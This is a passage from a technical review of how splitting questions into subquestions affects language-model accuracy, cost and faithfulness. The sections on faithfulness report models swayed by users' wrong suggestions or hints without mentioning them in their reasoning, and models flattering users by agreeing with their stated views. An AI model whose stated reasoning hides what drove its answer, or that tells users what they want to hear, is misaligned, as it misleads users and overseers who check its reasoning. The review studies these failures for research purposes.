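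Splitting can also increase the error. With only four possible answers, choosing directly gives a relative error of 2, while two yes-or-no steps give 2.8. Nadgir and colleagues put the threshold at $e^{d/2}$ options per step. If the steps already have fewer options than that, a longer chain increases the error. If they have more, lengthening the chain helps up to the optimal depth and eventually starts to hurt.

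The paper tests the power law with an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. When the classes were merged or split by meaning, the error grew roughly as $m^{0.31}$, where $m$ is the number of classes. When they were merged at random, the error hardly depended on $m$, because a randomly merged class covers scattered regions of the input space and the theory requires connected ones. Reducing the number of options therefore makes a step easier only if the options form natural groups.

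To test the claims about depth, Nadgir and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on artificial logic problems with a tree structure. The error was lowest when every level of the tree had the same number of branches. Longer chains raised the error when each step had few options and lowered it when each had many, as the theory predicts.

The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. Nadgir and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 mathematics problems with five prompts, ranging from one that asked for only the important steps to one that asked the model to check every step twice. The error was generally lowest at an intermediate length. However, the longer prompts asked for more explanation and checking, which isn't the same as splitting the problem into more steps. For the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition,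 Nadgir and colleagues grouped the problems by length of reasoning and chose the cut-offs that gave the clearest signal. Even so, the hardest group had no clear optimum. They acknowledge that these experiments don't definitively prove that an optimal length exists.

Applying the theory to supplied subquestions also has problems. It compares upper limits on the error, which may not be equally tight for a direct answer and a chain. It assumes that the model can identify the plausible next steps and errs only in choosing among them, so it leaves out errors caused by a bad split. And nobody knows $d$ for a question such as whether to close a maternity ward, so a user can't use the formula to choose between four subquestions and eight. The theory's qualitative prediction about model strength is easier to use. Nadgir and colleagues argue that a more capable model captures more of a task's dimensions,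 which raises the effective $d$ and lowers the best number of steps.

### Several tasks in one call

A user can split a question into many subquestions without making many calls by putting them all into one prompt. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, studied what happens to a task when it shares a prompt with others. For each model, they kept only tasks that the model had solved in all three attempts, then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these unrelated tasks into a single prompt.

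Accuracy fell by more than would be expected from the error rates on single tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when it answered ten questions together. Choosing tasks by past success could have exaggerated the loss, since some of those successes were lucky. Li and colleagues avoided this by remeasuring accuracy on single tasks in fresh runs.

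The models weren't running out of room, since most responses used less than a quarter of the available context. Instead, they wrote less reasoning for each task. If $T(k)$ is the length of reasoning on a task that shares a prompt with $k-1$ others, then in the open-weight models (those whose parameters are public)

$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{-0.54},$$

where the exponent is the median over models and datasets, with a range from $-0.88$ to $-0.04$. At the median, a task gets 55% of its usual reasoning in a prompt with three tasks and 29% in a prompt with ten. Ten tasks together therefore get only about three times as much reasoning as one task gets alone.

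Models shortened their reasoning by about the same share on long and short tasks, but failed much more often on tasks that needed long reasoning. Li and colleagues describe this as an implicit thinking budget, which leaves enough reasoning for short tasks but too little for long ones. When they forced models to stop reasoning early on single tasks, accuracy fell in the same pattern, and generally by more, which supports this explanation. They don't know why the models shorten their reasoning.

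The drop didn't appear on two datasets that need little reasoning, one with one-word factual answers and one with yes-or-no questions. Short factual subquestions like those in the First Lady chain can therefore probably share a prompt, while a subquestion that needs a long derivation is better asked alone. Li and colleagues tested a version of this rule by putting robust tasks into large groups and fragile ones into small groups. This used 43% fewer tokens on average than solving every task separately, with no loss of accuracy. The average excludes AIME, where nearly every task had to be solved separately.

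The right grouping depended on the model. The accuracy losses of individual tasks had a correlation of 0.81 across prompts of different sizes within one model, but only 0.24 between models. These tasks were all independent of one another, so the results may differ for subquestions that build on earlier sub-answers.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, found a similar decline and proposed a different cause. They gave models several unrelated AIME problems in a single query and scored only the last one. All five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when others came before it. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better, but the researchers tested them only with one and four problems per query because of the cost.

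Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to interference from the model's own earlier reasoning. They measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, while three of the models worked on the fourth problem. In the middle and later layers, 10% to 16.5% of the attention went to the first three problems. The models were still drawing on irrelevant text, but this doesn't establish that it caused the errors. Shorter reasoning on the last problem could also produce the decline.

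Both explanations are reasons to give a demanding step its own call. Golikov and colleagues add that separate calls have a drawback when the steps are very small, because the system has to keep summarising its progress and may lose useful information each time. They leave the best step size an open question.

### One step per call, with a vote

Separate calls also let a system repeat each step and take a vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In an earlier test they cite, leading models were reliable only up to five or six disks.

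Their system, MAKER, uses separate calls for each move. It keeps sampling answers until one of them is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. The right answer then wins with probability

$$P = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

Without voting, a model with 99% accuracy per move would make a mistake about once every 100 moves. If the winner must lead by three votes, the error rate drops to about one in a million moves, but the chance of a flawless solution is still only 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. MAKER also discards malformed replies, because a formatting error may be a sign of faulty reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues report that MAKER solved the whole puzzle without a mistake and that small models without special training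 in reasoning were good enough.

Voting makes finer splits more useful. With the invented rates from the start of this section and a required lead of two votes, the final answer is right 84% of the time with one step, 96% with two, 98.9% with four and 99.2% with eight, so eight steps now do slightly better than four.

But voting can also improve a direct answer, and on these numbers splitting then has no advantage. The eight-step version takes about 17 calls on average. With the same number of calls, the model could answer the whole question repeatedly until one answer led by seven votes, and according to the formula that answer would have a 99.7% chance of being right.

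A model with 70% accuracy rarely has a 70% chance of getting each question right. If it almost always gets 70 out of 100 questions right and almost always gets the other 30 wrong, voting on direct answers leaves it at 70%. Splitting can help it answer some of those 30 correctly, but only if it usually gets their individual steps right. Meyerson and colleagues similarly say that, for their method to work, the right answer to each step must be likely to come up and no wrong answer may be more likely. In the million-move puzzle, single moves meet this condition but the full solution doesn't, because a model would almost never produce the whole sequence correctly in one attempt.

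The method also requires a definition of a step. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the steps have been defined in advance, and they treat finding the best decomposition as a separate problem. In the Towers of Hanoi, a step is one move, the next call needs no history beyond the position of the disks, and two votes agree if they name the same move. The question about the maternity ward has no such natural unit. Two sensible answers to "How would closure affect patient safety?" will rarely match word for word, so another model would have to judge which answers agree. If the decomposition leaves out a consideration, voting on the subquestions can't supply it, even if every vote is unanimous.

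### The disputed case of fact-checking

Many fact-checking systems split a text into smaller claims, search for evidence on each, have a *verifier* model judge each claim against the evidence, and combine the judgements. Judging each claim amounts to answering a subquestion about whether it is true. Researchers have reported both gains and losses from such splitting.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, compared three published splitting methods, VeriScore, Wice and FactScore, with no splitting. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts, for which guessing scores 50%:

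| Texts and verifier | No split | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT responses, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT responses, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

FactScore makes the finest splits, averaging 3.9 claims per Wikipedia text and 8.7 per ChatGPT response. It gave the best result with AlignScore, the weakest verifier, and the worst result in all other rows of the results table.

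Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. They cite a similar finding by the creators of FELM, the benchmark that supplied the ChatGPT responses. Splitting the responses into claims made ChatGPT more accurate as a verifier and GPT-4 less accurate. A strong verifier can already handle the whole text, so it gains little from simpler claims but still suffers from the errors that splitting and searching introduce. Hu and colleagues write the two accuracies as

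$$A_{\text{split}} = A(k_d)(1 - E), \qquad A_{\text{whole}} = A(k_o)(1 - e_r),$$

where $A(k)$ is the verifier's accuracy on inputs of complexity $k$, $k_d$ and $k_o$ are the complexities of the claims and of the original text, $e_r$ is the error from a single search, and $E$ is the combined error from splitting and repeated searches. They didn't measure $E$ or $e_r$, so the formula can explain a gain or a loss afterwards but can't predict one.

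The pattern also depends on the measure. With MiniCheck on ChatGPT responses, FactScore raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 48.1 to 67.5, while balanced accuracy fell slightly. Because balanced accuracy didn't rise too, the F1 gain, which Hu and colleagues call a significant improvement, may mean that the system became more willing to give one of the two verdicts without getting better at telling true texts from false ones. The differences of about two points in the last two rows are also small for 184 responses.

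The three methods produce claims that differ in quality as well as number. FactScore often produces redundant fragments, while VeriScore tends to drop context. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for such errors and revise the claims, FactScore's balanced accuracy with GPT-4o-mini on ChatGPT responses rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. Much of the apparent harm from fine splitting may therefore have come from badly written claims, although the revision could also have reduced the number of claims.

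In another experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the number of claims more directly. They built 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from fact-checked Bing Chat responses and told GPT-4o to split each text into an exact number of claims, from two to nine. For single sentences, any splitting lowered the F1 score. For longer texts, the score generally rose and then fell as the number of claims grew, and it was always highest when there were no more claims than sentences. Longer texts could thus be split into more claims before the score fell, much as least-to-most prompting helped most on longer problems.

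Later work has tried to match how finely a claim is split to the verifier that checks it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes how fine-grained a claim is by its level of *atomicity* and reports that the level at which a verifier is most confident differs between verifiers. With the same retrieval method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident at level 0 and a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter T5 model at level 2. A verifier can be confidently wrong, however, so the level with the highest confidence may not be the most accurate.

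*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains a model to write claims for one particular verifier, a version of MiniCheck. This model did best in three of six settings. Larger models with ordinary prompts did best in one, and VeriScore or simple prompts did best on the FELM and Bing Chat responses. The trained model's results were worse with a verifier it hadn't been trained for. This fits the idea that the best split depends on which model answers the subquestions, but the second verifier may also have been worse at the task to begin with.

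## Whether each subquestion is answered with or without the surrounding context

When a model answers a subquestion in a separate call, the prompt may or may not include the original question. Leaving the original question out keeps anything misleading in it from influencing the answer, but can also withhold facts the model needs. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two arrangements on a model from Anthropic, where nearly all its authors worked.

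They were mainly interested in *faithfulness*, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the model's answer. Turpin and colleagues had earlier found that a chain of thought could justify an answer influenced by a social stereotype without mentioning it. Lanham and colleagues had found that models often kept their answers when the chain of thought was cut short or contained planted mistakes. In both cases, reading the reasoning is a poor way to check how the model reached its answer.

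### Three methods

Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions and compared three ways for it to reason before choosing an option. With chain of thought, they let the model reason first, then asked for the most likely answer in a follow-up message.

With *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model still writes a single output, made up of subquestions and sub-answers. To decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it writes a subquestion about when The Shins formed and answers 1996, then does the same for Paramore and answers 2004. The original question, the options and the earlier sub-answers remain in the context throughout.

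*Factored decomposition* answers subquestions in separate calls. One example in the prompt asks for the sum of the largest prime and the largest odd number between 1 and 10. The model first lists all the subquestions, leaving blanks where one depends on the answer to another. Listing the primes and listing the odd numbers don't depend on other answers, so the model does each in a call that includes neither the original question nor the other subquestion. It then gets both answers back and updates the subquestions, filling in blanks and rewording or dropping some as needed. In the next round it picks the largest number from each list, and in the last it adds 7 and 9. When the model signals that it has enough information, a final call gives it the original question, the options, and all the subquestions with their answers.

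The instructions for factored decomposition differ from those for the other methods in ways that affect the results. They tell the model that someone else will answer each subquestion without seeing the original, so it should quote passages in full and never write "the teacher" without explaining who that is. The model answering a subquestion may reply "Unknown". The instructions for the final call describe the sub-answers as carefully selected for accuracy and tell the model to "defer to them on all matters".

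The model was a fine-tuned version of the base model behind Claude 1.3. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested it on 300 questions from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA (only its yes-or-no questions), StrategyQA (questions like the one about Aristotle's laptop), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They drew five samples at a time and kept the one that another model, trained to predict people's preferences, rated highest. Every method that used examples had the same 14 example questions. These are the percentages correct:

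| | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No reasoning, no examples | 77.0 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 61.0 | 72.8 |
| No reasoning, with examples | 77.0 | 79.0 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 79.7 |
| Chain of thought | 87.3 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 77.3 | 85.6 |
| Factored decomposition | 83.0 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 75.3 | 81.8 |

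Chain of thought and chain-of-thought decomposition differed by 0.4 points, which is well within noise. Factored decomposition scored 4.2 points below chain of thought, which is nearly three standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. Writing the reasoning as subquestions did not detectably lower the score, but answering them in isolation did. Poor prompt preparation is unlikely to explain the drop, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues originally chose the example questions for the factored prompt and kept revising that prompt to fix failures.

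### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested faithfulness by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step, asked for an answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer after the full reasoning. If the model reaches the same answer after one step, the later steps probably contributed little. They plotted the share of matching answers against the share of the reasoning shown, and scored each method by the area between this curve and the 100% line. A higher score means the answer depended on more of the reasoning. Chain of thought scored 10.8, chain-of-thought decomposition 11.7, and factored decomposition 20.5.

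This version of the test misses a step that makes the model more confident without changing its choice. *LIFT* (2025) uses a version based on probabilities. For a question $q$, answer $a$ and reasoning steps $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the score of step $i$ is

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}),$$

which is zero if removing step $i$ and everything after it makes no difference to the probability of the answer.

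In the corruption test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model put a mistake into one step, rewrite the steps after it, and answer again. For example, when asked whether Bright Eyes and Disturbed are both American rock bands, the model changed its answer after the corrupted step described Disturbed as a British hip hop band. Corruption changed 9.6% of answers with chain of thought, 28.7% with chain-of-thought decomposition and 33.6% with factored decomposition.

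Chain-of-thought decomposition is barely distinguishable from chain of thought under truncation but three times as sensitive to corruption. The instruction to defer to the sub-answers can't explain this greater sensitivity, since only factored decomposition used it. But the instruction may explain some of factored decomposition's further rise to 33.6% under corruption and some of its high truncation score, so isolation itself may not have made the model rely more on the sub-answers at all.

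The low figure for chain of thought is also open to question. In one example, the planted mistake is that seeing a full moon turns a person into a werewolf. The model then writes that nothing special happens when someone sees a full moon, and answers accordingly. The test counts the unchanged answer as a sign that the model ignored its reasoning, but the answer matches the conclusion of the written reasoning, which contradicts the planted mistake.

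### A wrong suggestion from the user

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether a misleading cue affected the answer, by adding a sentence in which the user says they think a wrong option is correct. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with chain-of-thought decomposition, 9.2 with factored decomposition, and 16.6 when the model saw examples but wrote no reasoning. They never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning, so someone reading that reasoning wouldn't have known the suggestion had an influence.

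Chain-of-thought decomposition did worst of the three methods, so using subquestions did not by itself protect against the suggestion. The benefit of factored decomposition most likely came from answering each subquestion in a separate call, though the instruction to defer to the sub-answers may have helped too.

A subtler cue, making "A" the right answer in every example, showed no clear difference between the methods. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with chain of thought and 2.8 with chain-of-thought decomposition, and rose by 2.1 with factored decomposition, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute to noise.

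Radhakrishnan and colleagues rescaled the test results and averaged them into a single faithfulness score, on which chain-of-thought decomposition scores higher than chain of thought. This ranking depends on how the tests are weighted. Someone concerned mainly about the influence of users' suggestions would reverse it, and the researchers make no claim about which tests matter more.

### What isolation removes

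*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as unfaithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer without appearing in the chain of thought. Factored decomposition partly prevents this, because a call that doesn't contain the user's suggestion can't be influenced by it. But the model still sees the whole question when it writes the subquestions and when it combines the sub-answers, so the suggestion can influence both steps. This may be why accuracy still fell by 9.2 points.

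Answering a subquestion in isolation also removes irrelevant material. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compares problems posed alone with the same problems posed next to another problem or late in a conversation, and reports that the extra context shortens the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they put many tasks into one prompt.

However, a separate call can also omit useful information. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' prompt includes "What is the dog's name?" as an example of a question whose proper answer is "Unknown". They report that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense alone and, when it got no answer, repeated them without fixing them. This probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy, but they don't say how often it happened.

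One of their additional tests shows how losing information can look like an improvement. They used questions on philosophy, politics and language research in which users first describe their own views. A model indifferent to those views would disagree with the user half the time. The model disagreed 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition, 4.7% with chain of thought and 5.2% with chain-of-thought decomposition.

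Radhakrishnan and colleagues think this result probably doesn't reflect resistance to flattery. The model seems to have failed to include the user's views in the subquestions, so it couldn't work out what the user wanted to hear. It also reasoned openly about the user's views on these questions, so its flattery wasn't hidden. They conclude that the result is not clear evidence of greater faithfulness.

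Answering each subquestion in a separate call removes any context the subquestion leaves out, whether that is a misleading opinion or a necessary fact. The benefit of isolation therefore depends on whether the model that writes the subquestions includes the right information.

### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

A changed final answer is a good sign in the corruption test, but it can be a problem when it results from a different decomposition. The final answer should change if a sub-answer becomes false in a way that matters, but not if someone replaces the decomposition with an equivalent one. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes a similar pair of tests for chains of thought, in which planted mistakes should affect the answer and paraphrases should not.

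A model that relies more on its sub-answers becomes more sensitive in both ways. Suppose it follows its sub-answers on a share $\lambda$ of questions and otherwise gives the answer it would have given anyway. A corruption that ought to change the answer then does so with probability $\lambda$. Now suppose that two reasonable decompositions lead to conflicting sub-answers on a share $\delta$ of questions. If conflicts are equally common whether or not the model follows its sub-answers, the final answers differ on a share

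$$\lambda\delta$$

of questions. With $\delta = 0.15$, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the model four times as responsive to real mistakes, but also raises the share of answers that depend on the choice of split from 3% to 12%. Only better decompositions, which lower $\delta$, can reduce the unwanted changes without also reducing the wanted ones.

We can roughly estimate $\lambda$ for the three methods. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If the share was exactly two-thirds for every method and the other corruptions had no effect on the answer, $\lambda$ was about 14% for chain of thought, 43% for chain-of-thought decomposition and 50% for factored decomposition. The figure for chain of thought is probably too low, because we counted cases like the full moon, where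 the model corrected the mistake, as cases where it ignored its reasoning.

One of their sample questions shows how much the answer can depend on the split. It asks when you should watch out for vampires, and the options are never (because vampires aren't real), at night, in dark places, and during the full moon. With chain-of-thought decomposition, the model first asked whether vampires are real and answered that they are fictional. It then asked when vampires are active in mythology and when that mythology says you would need to watch out for them, and it chose "at night".

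With factored decomposition, the model asked whether vampires exist according to folklore, when they are active, and whether the moon affects them. A fourth subquestion combined the three sub-answers and received the answer "During a new moon", and the model then chose "in dark places". In both cases a sub-answer said that vampires don't exist, but later subquestions about mythology led the model away from the sensible option. These results come from one run per method, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

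Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't report how often the methods gave different answers to the same question. The methods' accuracies imply that chain of thought and factored decomposition disagreed on at least 4.2% of questions, and on up to 32.2% if they never failed on the same question. For chain of thought and chain-of-thought decomposition, the range is 0.4% to 28.4%.

They also did not test whether an equivalent decomposition would have led to the same answer. The model wrote new subquestions for each method, as the vampire example shows, so both the decomposition and the context changed. Madhwal and colleagues avoid this problem with newer models by holding a hand-checked decomposition fixed.

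### Spelling out the decomposition or hinting at it

A decomposition can also guide a model that keeps working on the whole question. Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023) tried this in *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* by training small models on questions about supplied passages. They used human-written decompositions in two ways. In the *explicit* version, the model answers the subquestions in turn, with earlier answers filled into blanks in later ones. In the *implicit* version, the model gets the original question, preceded by a few tags naming the operations in the decomposition.

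One question asks who co-founded View Askew Productions and produced many films starring Jason Lee. The explicit version asks for the co-founders, then for the producers, and then for whoever is in both groups. The implicit version puts the tags "select" and "intersection" before the original question. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA for two models with 7 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs:

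| | Alpaca | LLaMA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole question, no decomposition | 59.9 | 59.8 |
| Subquestions, answers filled in | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| Same, with earlier subquestions in view | 53.8 | 57.7 |
| Same, with all subquestions and answers in view | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| Whole question with tags | 57.0 | 60.9 |
| Whole question with tags in random order | 58.3 | 50.9 |

No way of using the decomposition clearly beat asking the whole question. Showing all the subquestions and answers improved on the basic explicit version for both models, which fits the idea that isolation removes useful context. But the basic explicit version was also at a disadvantage in training, because the procedure could correct only how the model handled the last subquestion. The scores don't show how much of the difference came from this disadvantage and how much from missing context.

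Shuffling the tags lowered LLaMA's score by 10 points and raised Alpaca's by 1.3. The 10-point drop is unexpected because the tags don't describe the content of the subquestions, but three training runs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from it.

Wei and colleagues found that subquestions helped when training data was scarce. They gave subquestions to a model with no training on HotpotQA and compared it with models trained on whole questions. With UnifiedQA, which had already been trained on other question-answering tasks, the trained models overtook the untrained one after 100 to 250 examples. With T5, a more general language model, the crossover came after 250 to 1,000. The researchers conclude that models can learn to decompose questions implicitly from a few hundred examples. The scores alone don't establish this, since a model can also improve by learning shortcuts specific to the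 benchmark.

They also examined 50 errors by the untrained model that used subquestions. In 40% of them, an earlier mistake carried through to the final answer. One question asked whether Deerhunter and Nine Lashes are both American Christian rock bands. The passage describes Deerhunter only as an American rock band, but the model answered yes to the subquestion about Deerhunter and so got the final answer wrong. In another 42%, the model wasn't really at fault. For example, it answered "Kevin Pollak" where the benchmark expected "Kevin Elliot Pollak".

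### Tests on newer models

Misleading cues still influence reasoning models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. The hints switched the answer to the suggested option in 20% to 45% of runs on average, depending on the model. In those runs, the models acknowledged the hint's influence in their reasoning 69.7% of the time overall, but only 53.9% when the hint was the professor's opinion.

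These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The 53.9% comes from a judge model that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A procedure that also accepted key phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, gave 97.3% for the same hint. The wording of the hints may matter too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, compared with 39% in a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues that Young cites, which used less explicit hints. Young's results show that the problem remains, but Young didn't test decomposition, so they don't show whether separate calls would reduce it.

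Reasoning models also complicate the corruption test, because they often detect mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine such models had solved, altered the reasoning at one of five points, and let each model continue from there. The models nearly always recovered from wrong steps and invented facts. For example, after a false claim about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem.

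Under the corruption test, these unchanged answers would count against the models, even though the models openly rejected the mistakes. A low rate of changed answers can mean that a model ignores its reasoning or that it checks its reasoning well. Telling the two cases apart requires reading what the model writes after the mistake.

Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, though the models still solved most of the problems. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the loss of phrases that express doubt, which appeared in 15.3% of sentences in ordinary reasoning but only 7.6% of sentences after a paraphrase. For most models, the reasoning also became much shorter. The comparison with the other changes isn't entirely even, because the paraphrase rewrote all the reasoning up to that point while the others affected a single step.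 Still, the models tolerated false steps better than harmless rewording, which is the opposite of the desired pattern.

Recovery may depend on whether the model can keep reasoning after the mistake. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the reasoning ended in a plausible but wrong value, models often copied it into their answers. Factored decomposition has a similar weakness, because the final call receives finished sub-answers and an instruction to trust them, even if the model could have caught a mistake in them.

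Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, tried factored decomposition on newer models, using their own prompts. They used 100 questions designed to elicit social biases. One question describes two women on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks which of them knew her material. For each detail in a question, they measured how much changing it affected the answer and how often the explanation cited it. The two measures correlate strongly when explanations cite the details that affect the answer.

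Factored decomposition raised this correlation from 0.78 with ordinary prompting to 0.83 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.73 to 0.78 for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma-4-12B. These increases are in the same direction as the 2023 result, but the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. A second measure was how much an explanation helps another model predict the answers to altered questions. On this measure, factored decomposition did slightly better than ordinary prompting for the Qwen models and worse for Gemma.

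Factored decomposition also didn't reduce the number of hidden influences on Qwen3.5-27B's answers, meaning details that affected the answers but didn't appear in the model's explanations. Luo and colleagues point out that the model still sees the full question when it chooses the subquestions, so these details can affect which subquestions it chooses. Their own method deletes the details that the explanation didn't cite and asks the question again. This halved the number of hidden influences for Qwen3.5-27B, from 12 to 6, but not for Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations cited different details from one run to the next.

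## Who writes the decomposition and how it is revised

A decomposition that looks sensible may still give wrong answers, so its writers usually have to revise it. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues describe how they did this at Ought, which developed the AI research assistant Elicit.

In their procedure, a developer writes the simplest split that a model can carry out, runs it on questions with known answers, and marks the results. For each wrong answer, the developer opens the *trace*, a record of every call and its output, and looks for the step that failed. The developer then splits that step further, or gives it more context or examples, and runs everything again, repeating this until the answers are good enough or the time and money run out. They used text-davinci-002, which could take in only about 4,000 tokens at once, too few for most full papers.

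### The placebo case

One task was to say whether a randomised controlled trial used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. In a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, for example, the placebo was the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle. In Elicit's existing method, a small ranking model picked the paragraph most relevant to the question, and text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone. This method classified 34 of 48 trials correctly and described 5 of 20 placebos correctly.

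All 14 misclassified trials had a placebo. In ten, the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of the placebo, and in the other four it mentioned one without describing it fully. Reppert and colleagues therefore wrote a new decomposition based on how they read such papers themselves.

The new split has two branches. The first identifies the trial's *arms* (the groups that received different treatments) and what each involved, and checks whether any of them looks like a placebo and whether participants could tell which arm they were in. If they could, this branch returns "unclear". The second branch checks whether each paragraph, in turn, shows that the trial used a placebo. A fixed rule then returns "yes" if at least one paragraph got a "yes" and none got a "no", and returns "no" otherwise. A last step merges the two branches.

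| | Classification (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elicit's method | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Final decomposition | 98% | 65% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |

In the traces, nearly all the useful results came from reading every paragraph. Whenever the branch about trial arms found an arm that looked like a placebo, it also concluded that participants might be able to tell it from the real treatment, so it returned "unclear". In the sample trace for the azithromycin trial, the model gave this answer even after describing the bottles as identical. The branch follows the steps a careful reader would take, but one unreliable sub-answer near the end made the rest of it useless.

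The keyword rule doesn't use a language model. If the paper contains a phrase such as "open-label", meaning that participants knew what they were getting, the rule classifies the trial as having no placebo. Otherwise it searches for words like "placebo" and takes the first sentence with a match as the description. It classified only two fewer trials correctly than the full decomposition, so most of the gain from 71% to 98% came from searching the whole paper. Both did worse on descriptions, where the rule got 2 of 20 right and the decomposition got 13.

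Even for descriptions, much of the gain came from finding the right text. Elicit's method doesn't attempt a description when it concludes there was no placebo, which accounts for 14 of its 15 failures. The new version ranks paragraphs by comparing them in pairs, then answers from several of the best. The sample is also very small, so getting 13 out of 20 right is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 41% and 85%.

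### Plausible refinements that failed

In a second task, the program had to list the experiments in a paper, the arms of each experiment, and how well the participants in each arm adhered to the treatment. Elicit's method got 53% of the adherence answers right. In 80% of its errors, it answered that the paper didn't mention adherence when the paper did. In all of these cases, the paragraph the method had chosen didn't mention adherence. When Reppert and colleagues supplied the right text by hand, accuracy rose to 77% with no other change.

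They replaced the ranking model with a new selection step. Text-davinci-002 reads each paragraph together with the question, and the program measures how probable the model finds the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If the tokens of this reply are $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the score is

$$\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Bigr),$$

the geometric mean of their probabilities. Paragraphs with a low score go on to the answering step.

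They then tried several refinements on top of this selection step. *Pruning* has the model look at all the selected paragraphs together and keep only the necessary ones. *Added context* inserts explanations from earlier parts of the paper, so that each paragraph makes sense alone. *Examples* are questions that experts have already answered, each with its supporting text, and they can go into either the selection step or the answering step. These are the percentages correct:

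| | Experiments (50) | Arms (50) | Adherence (135) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Elicit's method | 40 | 55 | 53 |
| New selection step | 55 | 78 | 61 |
| New selection, pruning | 60 | 70 | 54 |
| New selection, examples for selecting | 65 | 72 | 55 |
| New selection, examples for selecting, pruning | 55 | 56 | 58 |
| New selection, added context | 65 | 75 | 54 |
| New selection, examples for answering | 70 | 86 | 70 |

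Four of the five refinements lowered accuracy on adherence, although each had a good rationale. For instance, Reppert and colleagues added context because the traces contained paragraphs that were unclear on their own. This helped with experiments but not with adherence, where they think the paragraphs were already clear and the extra text was a distraction.

Examples in the answering step helped on all three subtasks, mainly by showing how much detail an answer should contain. For one trial, the model's answer without examples included only that both groups had good compliance, but with examples it also included the average daily intake of about 400 kcal.

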